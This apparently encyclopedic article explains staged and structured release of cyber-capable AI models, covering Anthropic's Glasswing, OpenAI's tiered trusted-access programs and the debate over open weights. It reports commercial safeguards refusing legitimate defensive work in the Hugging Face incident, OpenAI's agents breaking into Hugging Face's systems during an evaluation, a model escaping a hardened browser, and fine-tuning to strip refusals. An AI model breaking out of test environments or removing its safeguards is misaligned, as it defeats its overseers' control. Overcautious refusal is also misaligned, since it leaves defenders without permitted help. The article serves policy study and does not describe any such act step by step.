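# Controlled release of security-relevant AI capabilities and learning from real-world use

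## What is controlled release, and where did the idea come from?

Controlled release means making an AI system available in stages, to selected users, or with restrictions on its use. Developers have used it for systems so good at finding software flaws, or at helping with dangerous biology, that open access could do serious harm. On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced such a system, Claude Mythos Preview, and withheld it from the public. It gave the model to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so they could find and fix flaws in their code. Anthropic gave two reasons in its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026): the model surpassed all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and similar models would soon spread, perhaps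 to developers less committed to safety.

On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026) remarked in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that a company also gains attention by calling its own product dangerous. Willison, a software developer who was not among the partners, still thought the caution was warranted. Maintainers of Linux and of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had recently begun to describe a stream of AI-written security reports, many of them good.

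### Basic terms

A security-relevant capability is an ability of an AI system that can be used for both protection and attack. Such abilities draw on dual-use knowledge. Knowing how to break software, for example, helps engineers repair a system but also helps intruders enter it. Knowledge about pathogens is also dual use.

A mistake that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD illustrates the remaining terms. OpenBSD is an operating system with a reputation for strong security, and many firewalls run on it. For 27 years, its networking code contained a mistake that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Such a mistake is called a vulnerability. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, in this case the data that crashes the machine. The vulnerability was also a zero-day while nobody who could fix it knew about it, because defenders had had no days to prepare. A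 patch is a code change that removes a vulnerability. Willison traced OpenBSD's patch to 25 March 2026, about two weeks before Anthropic's public announcement.

That order of events follows the custom of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a vulnerability privately to the maintainer and publishes it after an agreed time. A common limit is ninety days, which gives the maintainer time to write a patch but makes the report hard to ignore. For flaws that still had no patch in April, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of the details, which lets it prove later what it knew without revealing it now.

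A safety classifier is a separate model or probe that flags or blocks dangerous requests and answers. For example, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers, describes automated monitors that look for signs of suspicious cyber activity and send high-risk traffic to an older, less capable model. An open-weight model is one whose weights are available for anyone to download. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's behaviour.

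### Four ways to limit access

Some fifty organizations were using Mythos Preview, although many people would call it a withheld model. The word "withheld" covers decisions that a developer can make separately.

A developer can stage a release over time. In 2019, OpenAI published four versions of GPT-2, an early language model, in increasing size over nine months, and anyone could download the newest version at each stage. A developer can also restrict access by user, as Anthropic did in April 2026. Differential access is a form of this restriction that gives defenders earlier, wider or less restricted access than other users. Restriction by use keeps access open but blocks certain tasks. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the example of Google's cloud service for analysing images, whose facial recognition worked only on a particular set of celebrities. Finally, a developer can withhold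 a system altogether, as DeepMind did when it described its language model Gopher publicly but let no outsider use it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists Gopher among several such cases.

Most current releases combine these limits. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) describes such a plan for its model GPT-6 Astra. General users would get the model without its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities, while a small group of testers would also get those capabilities. OpenAI would later expand that group through a program for defenders.

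### Why a developer can withdraw a service but not a file

All limits on who can use a model, and for what, depend on where the model runs. When someone uses a model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, the model runs on a server that the developer controls, and the user receives only the answer. The developer can therefore tie each request to an account, run classifiers on it, cap the number of requests, suspend a customer, and change any of these rules the next day.

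A downloaded model runs on the user's own machine, so the developer never sees the requests and can't delete the copies. The user can also fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) to remove restrictions the developer built into the weights, such as its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

Shevlane explained the difference by describing software as both information, which people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool, which people can use without knowing how it works. Access through a server works much like a keycard, which opens certain rooms without giving its holder the means to make another card. Shevlane called this arrangement structured access. It needs controls on use, which govern who may do what with the system, and controls on modification and reproduction, which stop users from getting around the use controls by altering or rebuilding the model.

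He argues against relying on secrecy about parts of a system because instructions for a dual-use technology do not divide into safe and dangerous parts. Microsoft researchers tried such a division with a chatbot, DialoGPT. They published the model but, because its answers were often offensive, withheld the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but users who found a substitute online had full use of it.

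Models offered only through a server can still leak. Customers can share passwords or screens, as Solaiman pointed out, and they can train an imitation on a model's answers. The weights can also leak. Stability AI, a company that makes image generators, at first offered Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later. Downloaded models can be partly protected by encrypting the weights so that they work only with a secret key, or by making a network so sensitive to change that fine-tuning ruins it. Shevlane reviewed several such protections and still judged control over local copies "an uphill struggle". Server access therefore only reduces the risk of leaks, but it lets a developer monitor use and withdraw the model, which is nearly impossible once people have downloaded copies.

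### GPT-2 and the first staged release

Security researchers and biologists had argued about responsible publication long before AI developers did, and OpenAI cited both fields when it raised the question for language models. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 14 February 2019) introduced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (weights). OpenAI published only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

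In May the company adopted a plan to release larger versions one at a time, pausing after each to study the effects, and to share the unreleased versions with selected partners.

| 2019 | Version released to the public | Other steps at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | OpenAI withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code |
| May | 355 million | Partners in AI and security received the two larger versions |
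| August | 774 million | Four research institutions were analysing the model, including the unreleased full version |
| November | 1.5 billion | OpenAI added a detector for text written by GPT-2 |

(OpenAI's earlier posts gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019), a technical report, explains the reasoning at length. Its main point is that time between releases lets a developer weigh risks and benefits as the models grow. For example, researchers at Cornell University, one of OpenAI's partners, asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The medium version scored 6.07, the next 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said it was more inclined to release the full model because the last step up added so little.

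OpenAI went ahead with the release despite other findings that weighed against it. A centre at the Middlebury Institute that studies extremism fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four ideologies and showed that it could generate propaganda for each. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate for real-world use.

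OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is weak evidence that no misuse occurred, because each public version was a download. OpenAI could not watch anyone use it and had to rely on public discussion and expert guesswork. The company conceded that it could not be aware of all threats and that determined actors could build such a model themselves. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recounts that one independent researcher announced his own copy and his intention to publish it in defiance of OpenAI. Staging delayed the full release by some months, during which the partners produced studies that might not otherwise have existed, but nobody could measure whether it prevented any harm.

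### From publication to access

Shevlane later argued that GPT-2's release was not structured access, because OpenAI controlled which files it published but not what happened afterwards. Model size was also an imprecise control, since the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks.

The company took a different route in 2020 with the successor, GPT-3. It let approved users reach the model only through a web interface and an API. OpenAI classed some uses as generally safe, such as extracting keywords, prohibited others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. It could enforce these rules because it could see the traffic. Shevlane acknowledged that revenue was a motive as well as safety, and the arrangement served both. He also addressed the objection that such control concentrates power in developers' hands, answering that governments or independent bodies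 could set the terms of access.

By 2023 release methods varied enough that Solaiman, who had moved to the AI company Hugging Face, classified them along a gradient of six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's site, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open with training data and all other components. More open releases make outside research and auditing easier but misuse harder to control. The scale is convenient, but it mixes the timing of a release with the technical means of access. For example, Solaiman listed GPT-2 as staged because of its original release, but noted that it might now count as downloadable.

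Solaiman's survey of systems from 2018 to 2022 found that closed and limited releases of language models became more common after GPT-2, especially for large companies' more powerful models. This may reflect caution, or it may equally reflect that large companies were the ones able to build such models and had commercial reasons to keep them to themselves. Her data cannot separate the two explanations.

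Once developers ran their models as services, they could learn from use in a way that had been impossible with GPT-2. In iterative deployment, they release successive systems and use what they learn from each to adjust safeguards and later releases. Staged release widens access to a given system or family of systems, whereas iterative deployment changes the system itself at each step, and with it the protections. In the first version of its safety framework, OpenAI (2023) credited its experience with iterative deployment for improvements in its safety infrastructure. Anthropic applied the same logic in its April 2026 plan to try new safeguards on a forthcoming model less dangerous than Mythos Preview and refine them there before working towards wide release of models as capable as Mythos.

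### Capability thresholds

In 2019 OpenAI made release decisions about each version of GPT-2 as it went along. Developers now write down in advance which abilities will trigger which precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) calls these thresholds critical capability levels, and in April 2026 it added another kind, tracked capability levels, in certain domains. OpenAI's thresholds have had the most visible effect on the release of cyber-capable models.

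The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches High, one of the framework's two levels for cybersecurity, if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It can do this by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases the model, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before it uses the model widely inside the company.

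A model is at Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- With suitable tools, and with no human intervening, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise novel strategies for attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish.

The High and Critical levels differ more in breadth and autonomy than in the kind of skill involved. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that even a High model might develop zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. The levels differ more sharply in their consequences. Precautions at Critical apply during development, whether or not OpenAI intends to release anything, and the 2025 text commits the company to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

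GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026, was the first model to launch under the High cyber rules. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition of High, but applied the rules because it could not rule that out. Later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were also at the High level. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, and on 1 September it confirmed the Critical designation, its first.

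This time the company had positive evidence, all from tests it ran or commissioned. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into exploits. OpenAI distrusted the score because material about those vulnerabilities might have been in the training data. It built a second test from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in V8, a widely used engine for running web code. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two zero-days during the test. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

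It is harder to tell how much the threshold itself slowed development. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI had already paused some frontier training for two weeks. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the designation. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. Under the framework, an internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. The same organization therefore sets the threshold, measures the model against it and decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. Legal requirements have begun to affect this process, and in May OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how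 its practices align with those in California and the European Union.

Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI acknowledged the limits under this designation would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own vulnerabilities.

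## Why give some users access before others?

OpenAI's limits on Astra will hinder some people who only want to repair their own systems. Developers and their critics disagree about whether this is acceptable. Some want defenders to have access first, while others would give it to anyone who can prove who they are. Advocates of openness want as few restrictions as possible, and the most cautious would release nothing until safeguards work.

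### Defenders first

Anthropic's case for Project Glasswing rests on its prediction that many other AI companies would soon have models like Mythos Preview. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the June announcement of a larger program, Anthropic expected this to happen within 6 to 12 months. If the prediction is right, withholding Mythos Preview from everyone would not prevent the danger, and defenders would lose months to prepare.

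One of the model's early finds shows why those months might matter. FFmpeg, which many programs use to encode and decode video, had contained a vulnerability for 16 years. Anthropic reported that automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. Defenders with ordinary tools might have kept missing it, while an attacker with an equally capable model could have found it. This is the best argument for giving defenders the model itself and not just a warning.

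Anthropic looked for partners whose software many people depend on. In June it added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. It had also promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations.

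The argument is weakest where it assumes that repairs will reach users in time. In June Anthropic itself wrote that the bottleneck was no longer finding vulnerabilities but verifying, disclosing and patching them. The AI newsletter Interconnects, in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, raised a similar doubt about how much people could fix during months of private access and what they would never fix.

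### How *Asymmetry by Design* chooses defenders

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, worked out a general method for such decisions a year earlier in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025). The institute complained that developers usually ask how people could misuse a cyber capability, but not which defenders could safely use it. If developers deny the capability to all defenders, attackers may still steal a model, build one or use an open one. The institute used the term "offensive overhang" for the resulting gap, in which organizations become more vulnerable as attackers adopt tools that defenders lack.

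It illustrated the alternative with a scenario in which a developer has built a model that can find complex vulnerabilities in code. The developer first sets a goal of reducing vulnerabilities in widely used open-source libraries, so the right users are security researchers and open-source developers. Before any broader release, the developer vets these users and, with the help of companies that build products on its model, gives them an agent that searches open-source code. A different goal would lead to different users. For example, a model that is good at detecting intrusions would be more useful to a national emergency response team than to a lone vulnerability researcher.

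The framework offers three approaches to access, which become stricter as the capability becomes more dangerous.

| Approach | When it fits | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk capabilities, including those that open models already match | Everyone, with extra help for chosen defenders | Little oversight of misuse |
| Manage access | Medium-risk and some higher-risk capabilities | Users in tiers, after checks on identity and purpose | Complex administration, which can delay legitimate users |
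| Deny by default | Capabilities that could give a criminal group the power of a state's hackers | A few selected defenders, or at the extreme only the developer and governments | Most defenders go without |

To choose among them, a developer first measures the model's cybersecurity skill. The institute suggested a scale from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The scale runs from 0, for no skill, through 3, for a practitioner, to 6, for a well-resourced state. The highest score counts, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another counts as a 5. Safeguards can lower the effective level. The institute used capability as a stand-in for risk because measuring risk directly would require detailed models of how attacks happen, which it admitted were still lacking.

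The developer then assesses potential users by two criteria. Maturity is how secure an organization is and how readily it can adopt new tools. Criticality is how much other people depend on it. The institute put three kinds of defender ahead of other users:

- **Keystone defenders** are both mature and critical. The examples include Apple, Microsoft, Linux, Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike and Cisco.
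- **Low-maturity critical actors** are organizations such as power companies, which often have old control systems and few AI experts. The institute advised helping them largely through their suppliers and security contractors.
- **Force multipliers** are mature but less critical, such as independent security researchers. They are numerous and hard to oversee, so they would be among the first to lose access if a model's capability rose sharply.

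Glasswing fits this order closely. The launch partners included all six of the keystone examples above, with Linux represented by the Linux Foundation, and the June expansion added more essential services and their software suppliers.

Users in different tiers would also get different capabilities. In the institute's example, keystone defenders could use the model with minimal safeguards. Smaller trusted organizations could ask it for an exploit that demonstrates a vulnerability, but not for a detailed plan to attack a particular target. Everyone else would get a version with safeguards against dual-use cyber tasks. The developer could keep the most dangerous models to itself and offer simulated attacks as a service, so that defenders learn their weaknesses without getting access to the model. The institute also proposed that developers agree on a standard head start, such as 90 days for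 major software makers to search their own systems for vulnerabilities.

The framework leaves a good deal to judgment. It sets no fixed score at which managed access should become denial, and no rule for how much a utility's importance should make up for its poor security. The institute also saw a danger in its own method, which would give attackers good reason to target the selected defenders to reach the model.

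### Access for anyone who can be verified

OpenAI presented its alternative on 14 April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the company's Trusted Access for Cyber program would grow to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI argued that risk depends on the user and the use as well as the model. It therefore wanted to decide access by objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to increasingly automate those decisions. It did not think it practical or appropriate to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who can use their most sensitive capabilities.

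Users in the program's highest tiers could ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to refuse fewer cybersecurity tasks. It could, for example, analyse a compiled program for vulnerabilities without the source code.

A central list will leave out most of the people who need help, because there are too many for any company to choose by hand. This is the main strength of OpenAI's case. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told CNN's Gold that defence should not be reserved for the biggest companies (*OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*). OpenAI was then opening the program to vetted government bodies, from federal agencies to local offices. Anthropic's own estimate supports her point. In June, the company wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced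 tools.

However, a developer can verify a user's identity without knowing what they intend to do. A verified user may later commit a crime, or a thief may take over an honest user's account. Wide access therefore also relies on monitoring, but OpenAI acknowledged that it sometimes sees little of how its models are used. Some customers have agreements under which OpenAI retains no data from their requests. Others reach the models through another company's platform, which can hide who is using them and why. OpenAI warned that it might limit the more permissive models in such cases. Defenders often have good reasons for wanting privacy, since their requests can reveal their own weaknesses. *Asymmetry by Design* adds that developers may compete for these customers by offering less monitoring.

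### Altman's criticism and OpenAI's own restrictions

In remarks to the podcaster Ashlee Vance later in April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of marketing through fear. The e-commerce news site Shopifreaks reported them in *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). Altman compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb, threatens to drop it and then offers to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". He also suggested that some people use safety to justify keeping AI in few hands, and said OpenAI would lean towards broader release.

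OpenAI was already restricting its own model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. AFP had reported a week earlier that only the highest tiers of OpenAI's program would get it. On 30 April Altman announced that GPT-5.5-Cyber would go first to "critical cyber defenders", according to TechCrunch's *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too*. Applicants had to describe their credentials and how they planned to use the model. On 7 May OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) confirmed a limited preview.

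Altman's remark about money was only partly fair. Anthropic had promised its partners up to $100 million in credits, so at first it was subsidizing them. After that, participants would pay $25 for each million tokens (pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced, so Anthropic also stood to gain customers. Both companies kept their most permissive cyber tools for selected users, but OpenAI took applications while Anthropic mostly chose its partners. By 6 October that difference had narrowed, because Anthropic had opened a three-tier program to applications from security teams and begun moving Glasswing members into it.

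### Open access

Some advocates of openness want AI companies to let far more people use their best models, and others want models that people can download and run themselves.

Joshua Saxe, who has worked in cybersecurity for many years, argues in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* for giving access to the widest possible range of defenders. He observes that testers whom companies hire to break into their networks succeed alarmingly often. He concludes that attackers already have plenty of ways in, so more zero-days would not help them much. Defenders have far more to gain, in his view, because they might eventually have a hundred AI agents finding and repairing faults for every human engineer. Reaching that point will take experiments by security staff, students and hobbyists as well as large companies. People also feared older tools such as Metasploit,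 a collection of ready-made exploits, but he thinks defenders benefited from them in the end.

Saxe relies heavily on the absence of any surge in successful attacks so far. He grants that many intrusions go undetected but argues that a large increase would be noticeable. That is reasonable evidence about the models attackers have had, but weaker evidence about what would happen if everyone had Mythos Preview, because access to that model was limited. The restrictions may have been unnecessary, or they may be part of the reason there was no surge. Saxe says he would support locking down a model if the evidence ever justified it.

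Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) argues for open models and tools. It attributes Mythos Preview's success to a whole system, including computing power and software built for finding flaws, rather than to the model alone. Smaller models in well-designed systems might therefore achieve similar results more cheaply. Open software also lets many people detect and verify a flaw, coordinate a response and distribute the repair, whereas only the vendor can do this for closed software. Secrecy protects closed software less than it used to, because AI can help attackers analyse compiled programs. An organization that runs an open model on its own machines can also inspect the system and keep sensitive data in-house.

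An attack on Hugging Face in July illustrates this argument. The company's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which meant submitting large amounts of real attack code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) describes the attack as one of the first real cases of its kind by autonomous AI. Red Hat, which sells open-source software, and *When guardrails go wrong*, an essay in favour of open weights, both cite the episode as evidence that open models help defenders.

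Hugging Face's experience shows that safeguards can fail the people they should protect. It is weaker evidence for open weights in particular, since a verified account with fewer restrictions might have worked as well if Hugging Face had obtained one before the attack. Hugging Face hosts open models and Red Hat sells open-source products, so both have a commercial interest in the argument for open weights.

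The weakest part of the argument for open access is the assumption that attackers would soon get equivalent models anyway. Restrictions would mostly hurt defenders in that case, but if the assumption is wrong, publishing a strong model permanently gives it to attackers as well.

### No release until safeguards work

Anthropic's position on general release is close to the most cautious one. In June it wrote that releasing Mythos-level capabilities to everyone would require highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had. Such safeguards must stop attackers without stopping defenders, and the commercial models' safeguards failed to do this in Hugging Face's case.

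The case for waiting until safeguards are proven is that testing them on the public can cause irreversible harm. A developer can close an account after an attack but can't undo the damage, and it may learn that a safeguard was too weak only when someone gets past it.

But this position depends on other developers waiting too. If one company holds back while its rivals publish similar models, defenders lose access but attackers don't. Anthropic's policy avoids this problem by applying the condition only to general release, so selected defenders can use the model before then.

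The condition is also hard to pin down, because someone must decide when a safeguard has worked well enough. On 9 June, a week after the expansion of Glasswing, Anthropic released a public version of Mythos called Fable 5. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Fable 5 has the same base model, but extra safeguards send requests on risky subjects, including cybersecurity and biology, to the older Claude Opus 4.8. This didn't break Anthropic's word, because the public still didn't get the most dangerous capabilities, but the restriction depends on how well the safeguards identify those requests. OpenAI was more confident. It wrote in April that its safeguards reduced cyber risk enough for broad release of its current models, and that it expected versions of those safeguards to be enough for more capable future models.

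### The head start as a small model

A simple formula makes the case for early access easier to examine. Suppose that widely used software contains N serious flaws that a new AI model could find. During the head start, defenders find a share d of them. Of the flaws they find, a share p gets a repair that users install before attackers catch up. The number left when attackers get an equivalent model is then

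N(1 − dp).

In a hypothetical case with 1,000 flaws (N = 1,000), defenders find 60% of them (d = 0.6), or 600. If they eliminate 30% of the flaws they find (p = 0.3), they remove 180 and leave 820. If they eliminate 80% (p = 0.8), they remove 480 and leave 520. Early access is much more useful in the second case, although the AI model and the number of discoveries are the same.

Because d and p are multiplied, a low value of one limits the benefit of raising the other. If p is 0.3, a model that found all 1,000 flaws would still leave 700 unrepaired. A developer could then do more good by paying for repairs than by improving the search. A longer head start also helps, but only if maintainers and users spend the extra time on repairs.

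The formula leaves out some effects that could change the answer. For example, a patch can reveal the flaw it removes. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program, then attack anyone who has not yet updated. Suppose that maintainers publish patches for 480 of the 600 flaws but users install only 180 of them in time. The formula gives 820 remaining flaws, but attackers have a clue to 300 of these from the patches.

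It also treats defenders as a single group. Suppose 700 of the flaws are in software whose maintainers have access and 300 are in software whose maintainers do not. With d = 0.6 and p = 0.8, the first group still has 364 flaws, and the second, which finds none, still has all 300. The total is 664 instead of 520, and almost half of the remaining flaws are in the excluded group's software. Yadav, in *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem*, gives the example of a hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta, which would have to rely on publicly available tools. The calculation leaves out the benefit outsiders get when a partner repairs shared software such as Linux and they install the update.

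The formula also leaves out flaws in new code. If programmers add 200 serious flaws during the head start, the total in the better case rises from 520 to 720. If they add more than 480, defenders finish with more flaws than they started with. Hugging Face warns that AI coding tools can make this worse in companies that reward engineers for producing features quickly. The same tools can also help. Some Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to check code before they release it.

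A final problem is that attackers do not always need a software flaw. *Asymmetry by Design* lists five sets of attacks on critical infrastructure from 2015 to 2021. All five exploited poor configuration, and three involved no major software vulnerability. For example, Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, had failed to require a second form of identification for remote access. Repairing software flaws would not have stopped that attack.

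### The facts behind the disagreement

The four positions depend partly on views about who should hold power and partly on facts, such as how long the head start lasts. Anthropic estimated 6 to 12 months, but later in June Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had already closed the gap. If he is right, restrictions mainly burden the defenders who lack access.

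The positions also differ on whether limiting access keeps attackers out. Giving defenders priority helps them only if attackers can't steal the model, use a partner's account or get past the safeguards on a public version. Advocates of open access expect attackers to do at least one of these, or to use another model.

Even a long and secure head start achieves little unless defenders use it to fix flaws. *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster, not new*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank, makes this point against tiered access. Defenders still have to find and patch flaws before attackers exploit them, and the institute considers that work a better strategy than rationing the best models.

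The last question is whether monitoring detects misuse. OpenAI's approach depends most on monitoring, because verification lets in many people the company can't know well. The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor its use, so Saxe and others look for misuse in the number of successful attacks. In both cases, a low count is reassuring only if most misuse would have been detected.

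## How do the access programs work?

An access program places fewer restrictions on approved users than on the public. The developer checks who the users are and what work they do, relaxes the safeguards that would block that work, and monitors how they use the model. OpenAI opened its first access program for cybersecurity in February 2026, and Anthropic followed in April. Both have since changed their rules several times. By November their programs looked much alike, each with a tier for defensive work and at least one more for people who attack systems with the owner's permission.

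### A testing firm applies to Anthropic

Imagine a small company that does penetration testing, which means breaking into clients' systems, with their consent, to show them their weaknesses. Its staff use one of Anthropic's public Claude models, but the safeguards keep blocking their requests for exploits. The help page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers that might solve the problem:

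- **Defense Access** covers work such as investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software and checking whether a reported vulnerability is real.
- **Red Team Access** adds penetration testing, simulated attacks and writing exploits.
- **Specialized Access** is for the few organizations that test critical systems such as power grids, aircraft operating systems and transfers between banks.

The firm needs Red Team Access. An administrator of its Claude account applies once for the whole company through an online portal. The administrator needs a government photo ID and the firm's legal name, address and registration number, and may also need to take a live selfie.

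The firm must also prove that it does this work. A recent credit for finding a vulnerability listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, is enough. So is a recognized testing accreditation or full membership of FIRST, an international forum of security response teams. A firm with none of these can still qualify if it has existed for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs at least two certified testers and supplies a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

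Applicants must also meet security requirements that make it harder for a thief to take over an approved account. Staff must log in by a method that a fake website can't capture, use accounts on the applicant's own domain, and work on devices the applicant controls. The applicant must also limit outgoing network connections and run background checks. Anthropic can check some of these requirements through its developer console, but it appears to rely on the applicant's word for others, such as background checks.

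Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. A firm that qualifies for the lower tier gets that access while it waits. A rejected firm can reapply after seven days.

Under the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic may reject an organization if its main business isn't defensive or if Anthropic can't confirm its identity. Anthropic also considers whether someone could force the organization to hand over its access, and is more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. In July, under an earlier version of the program, Anthropic told applicants that it expected to reject some eligible ones by mistake.

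Once Anthropic approves the firm, the administrator switches on the new permissions in a separate workspace and adds up to 75 people, all from the team named in the application. If the firm exceeds this limit, every workspace loses the permissions until the firm is back within the limit.

The testers can now ask for exploits, but only for use on their own company's systems. To test clients' systems, which is the firm's whole business, they need a second approval that takes about a week. Under that approval, the firm's staff operate the model and review its work, and the client receives only the finished report or repaired code.

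Every tier prohibits certain uses, including mass destruction of data, attacks that overload a service, physical damage, extortion and election interference. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that even for Red Team users, safeguards still block ransomware deployment and tests of high-risk safety systems. The safeguards also block some permitted work by mistake.

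Anthropic uses automated systems to flag suspicious activity, and by default people can review those flags. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees violations of its policies. A firm that serves clients without the second approval can also lose its place in the program.

Individuals, such as independent researchers, can apply only for Defense Access. Their application is easier and requires a paid account, a photo ID, and a description of their work.

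### OpenAI's program from February to August

OpenAI began with an experimental program. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which OpenAI published on 5 February alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The request might come from a maintainer preparing a repair or an intruder who has stolen the code, so the company also considered information about the user. Individuals could pass an automated identity check to face fewer obstacles, and a small number of organizations could get more permissive models by invitation. Approved users were still not allowed to steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems without permission.

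In April OpenAI added tiers to its cyber defense program and gave the highest tier access to GPT-5.4-Cyber. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, individuals got access by verifying their identity on a web page, while companies asked an OpenAI representative to approve a whole team.

By 7 May, OpenAI offered three levels of access to the next generation: ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI illustrated the difference with a user who asks for a working exploit to confirm that a repair holds. The exploit targets a published vulnerability in React Server Components, a tool for building websites.

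When asked to write an exploit, ordinary GPT-5.5 blocks the request or offers safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With Trusted Access, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. If the user asks it to run the exploit against a live website, it refuses and offers to plan checks of systems the user owns, whereas GPT-5.5-Cyber accepts the request.

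The user in the top-tier example gives no evidence of owning the website or having permission to attack it, so OpenAI must rely on vetting the user beforehand and monitoring afterwards. From 1 June it required individuals with access to the most permissive models to turn on stronger account protection. Organizations could instead attest that their own login system resisted phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving away their login details.

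On 10 August OpenAI announced two access tiers under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders. Daybreak Blue provides GPT-5.6 Sol without the separate safeguards that screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained further for advanced security work.

The difference matters because a model can have two layers of protection. Safety classifiers sit outside the model and can be switched off for a particular user. Training also teaches the model itself to refuse some requests, and it still tends to refuse them when the classifiers are off. OpenAI measured the result with a set of advanced requests, such as combining several exploits into one attack or getting past a login.

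| Model and access | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

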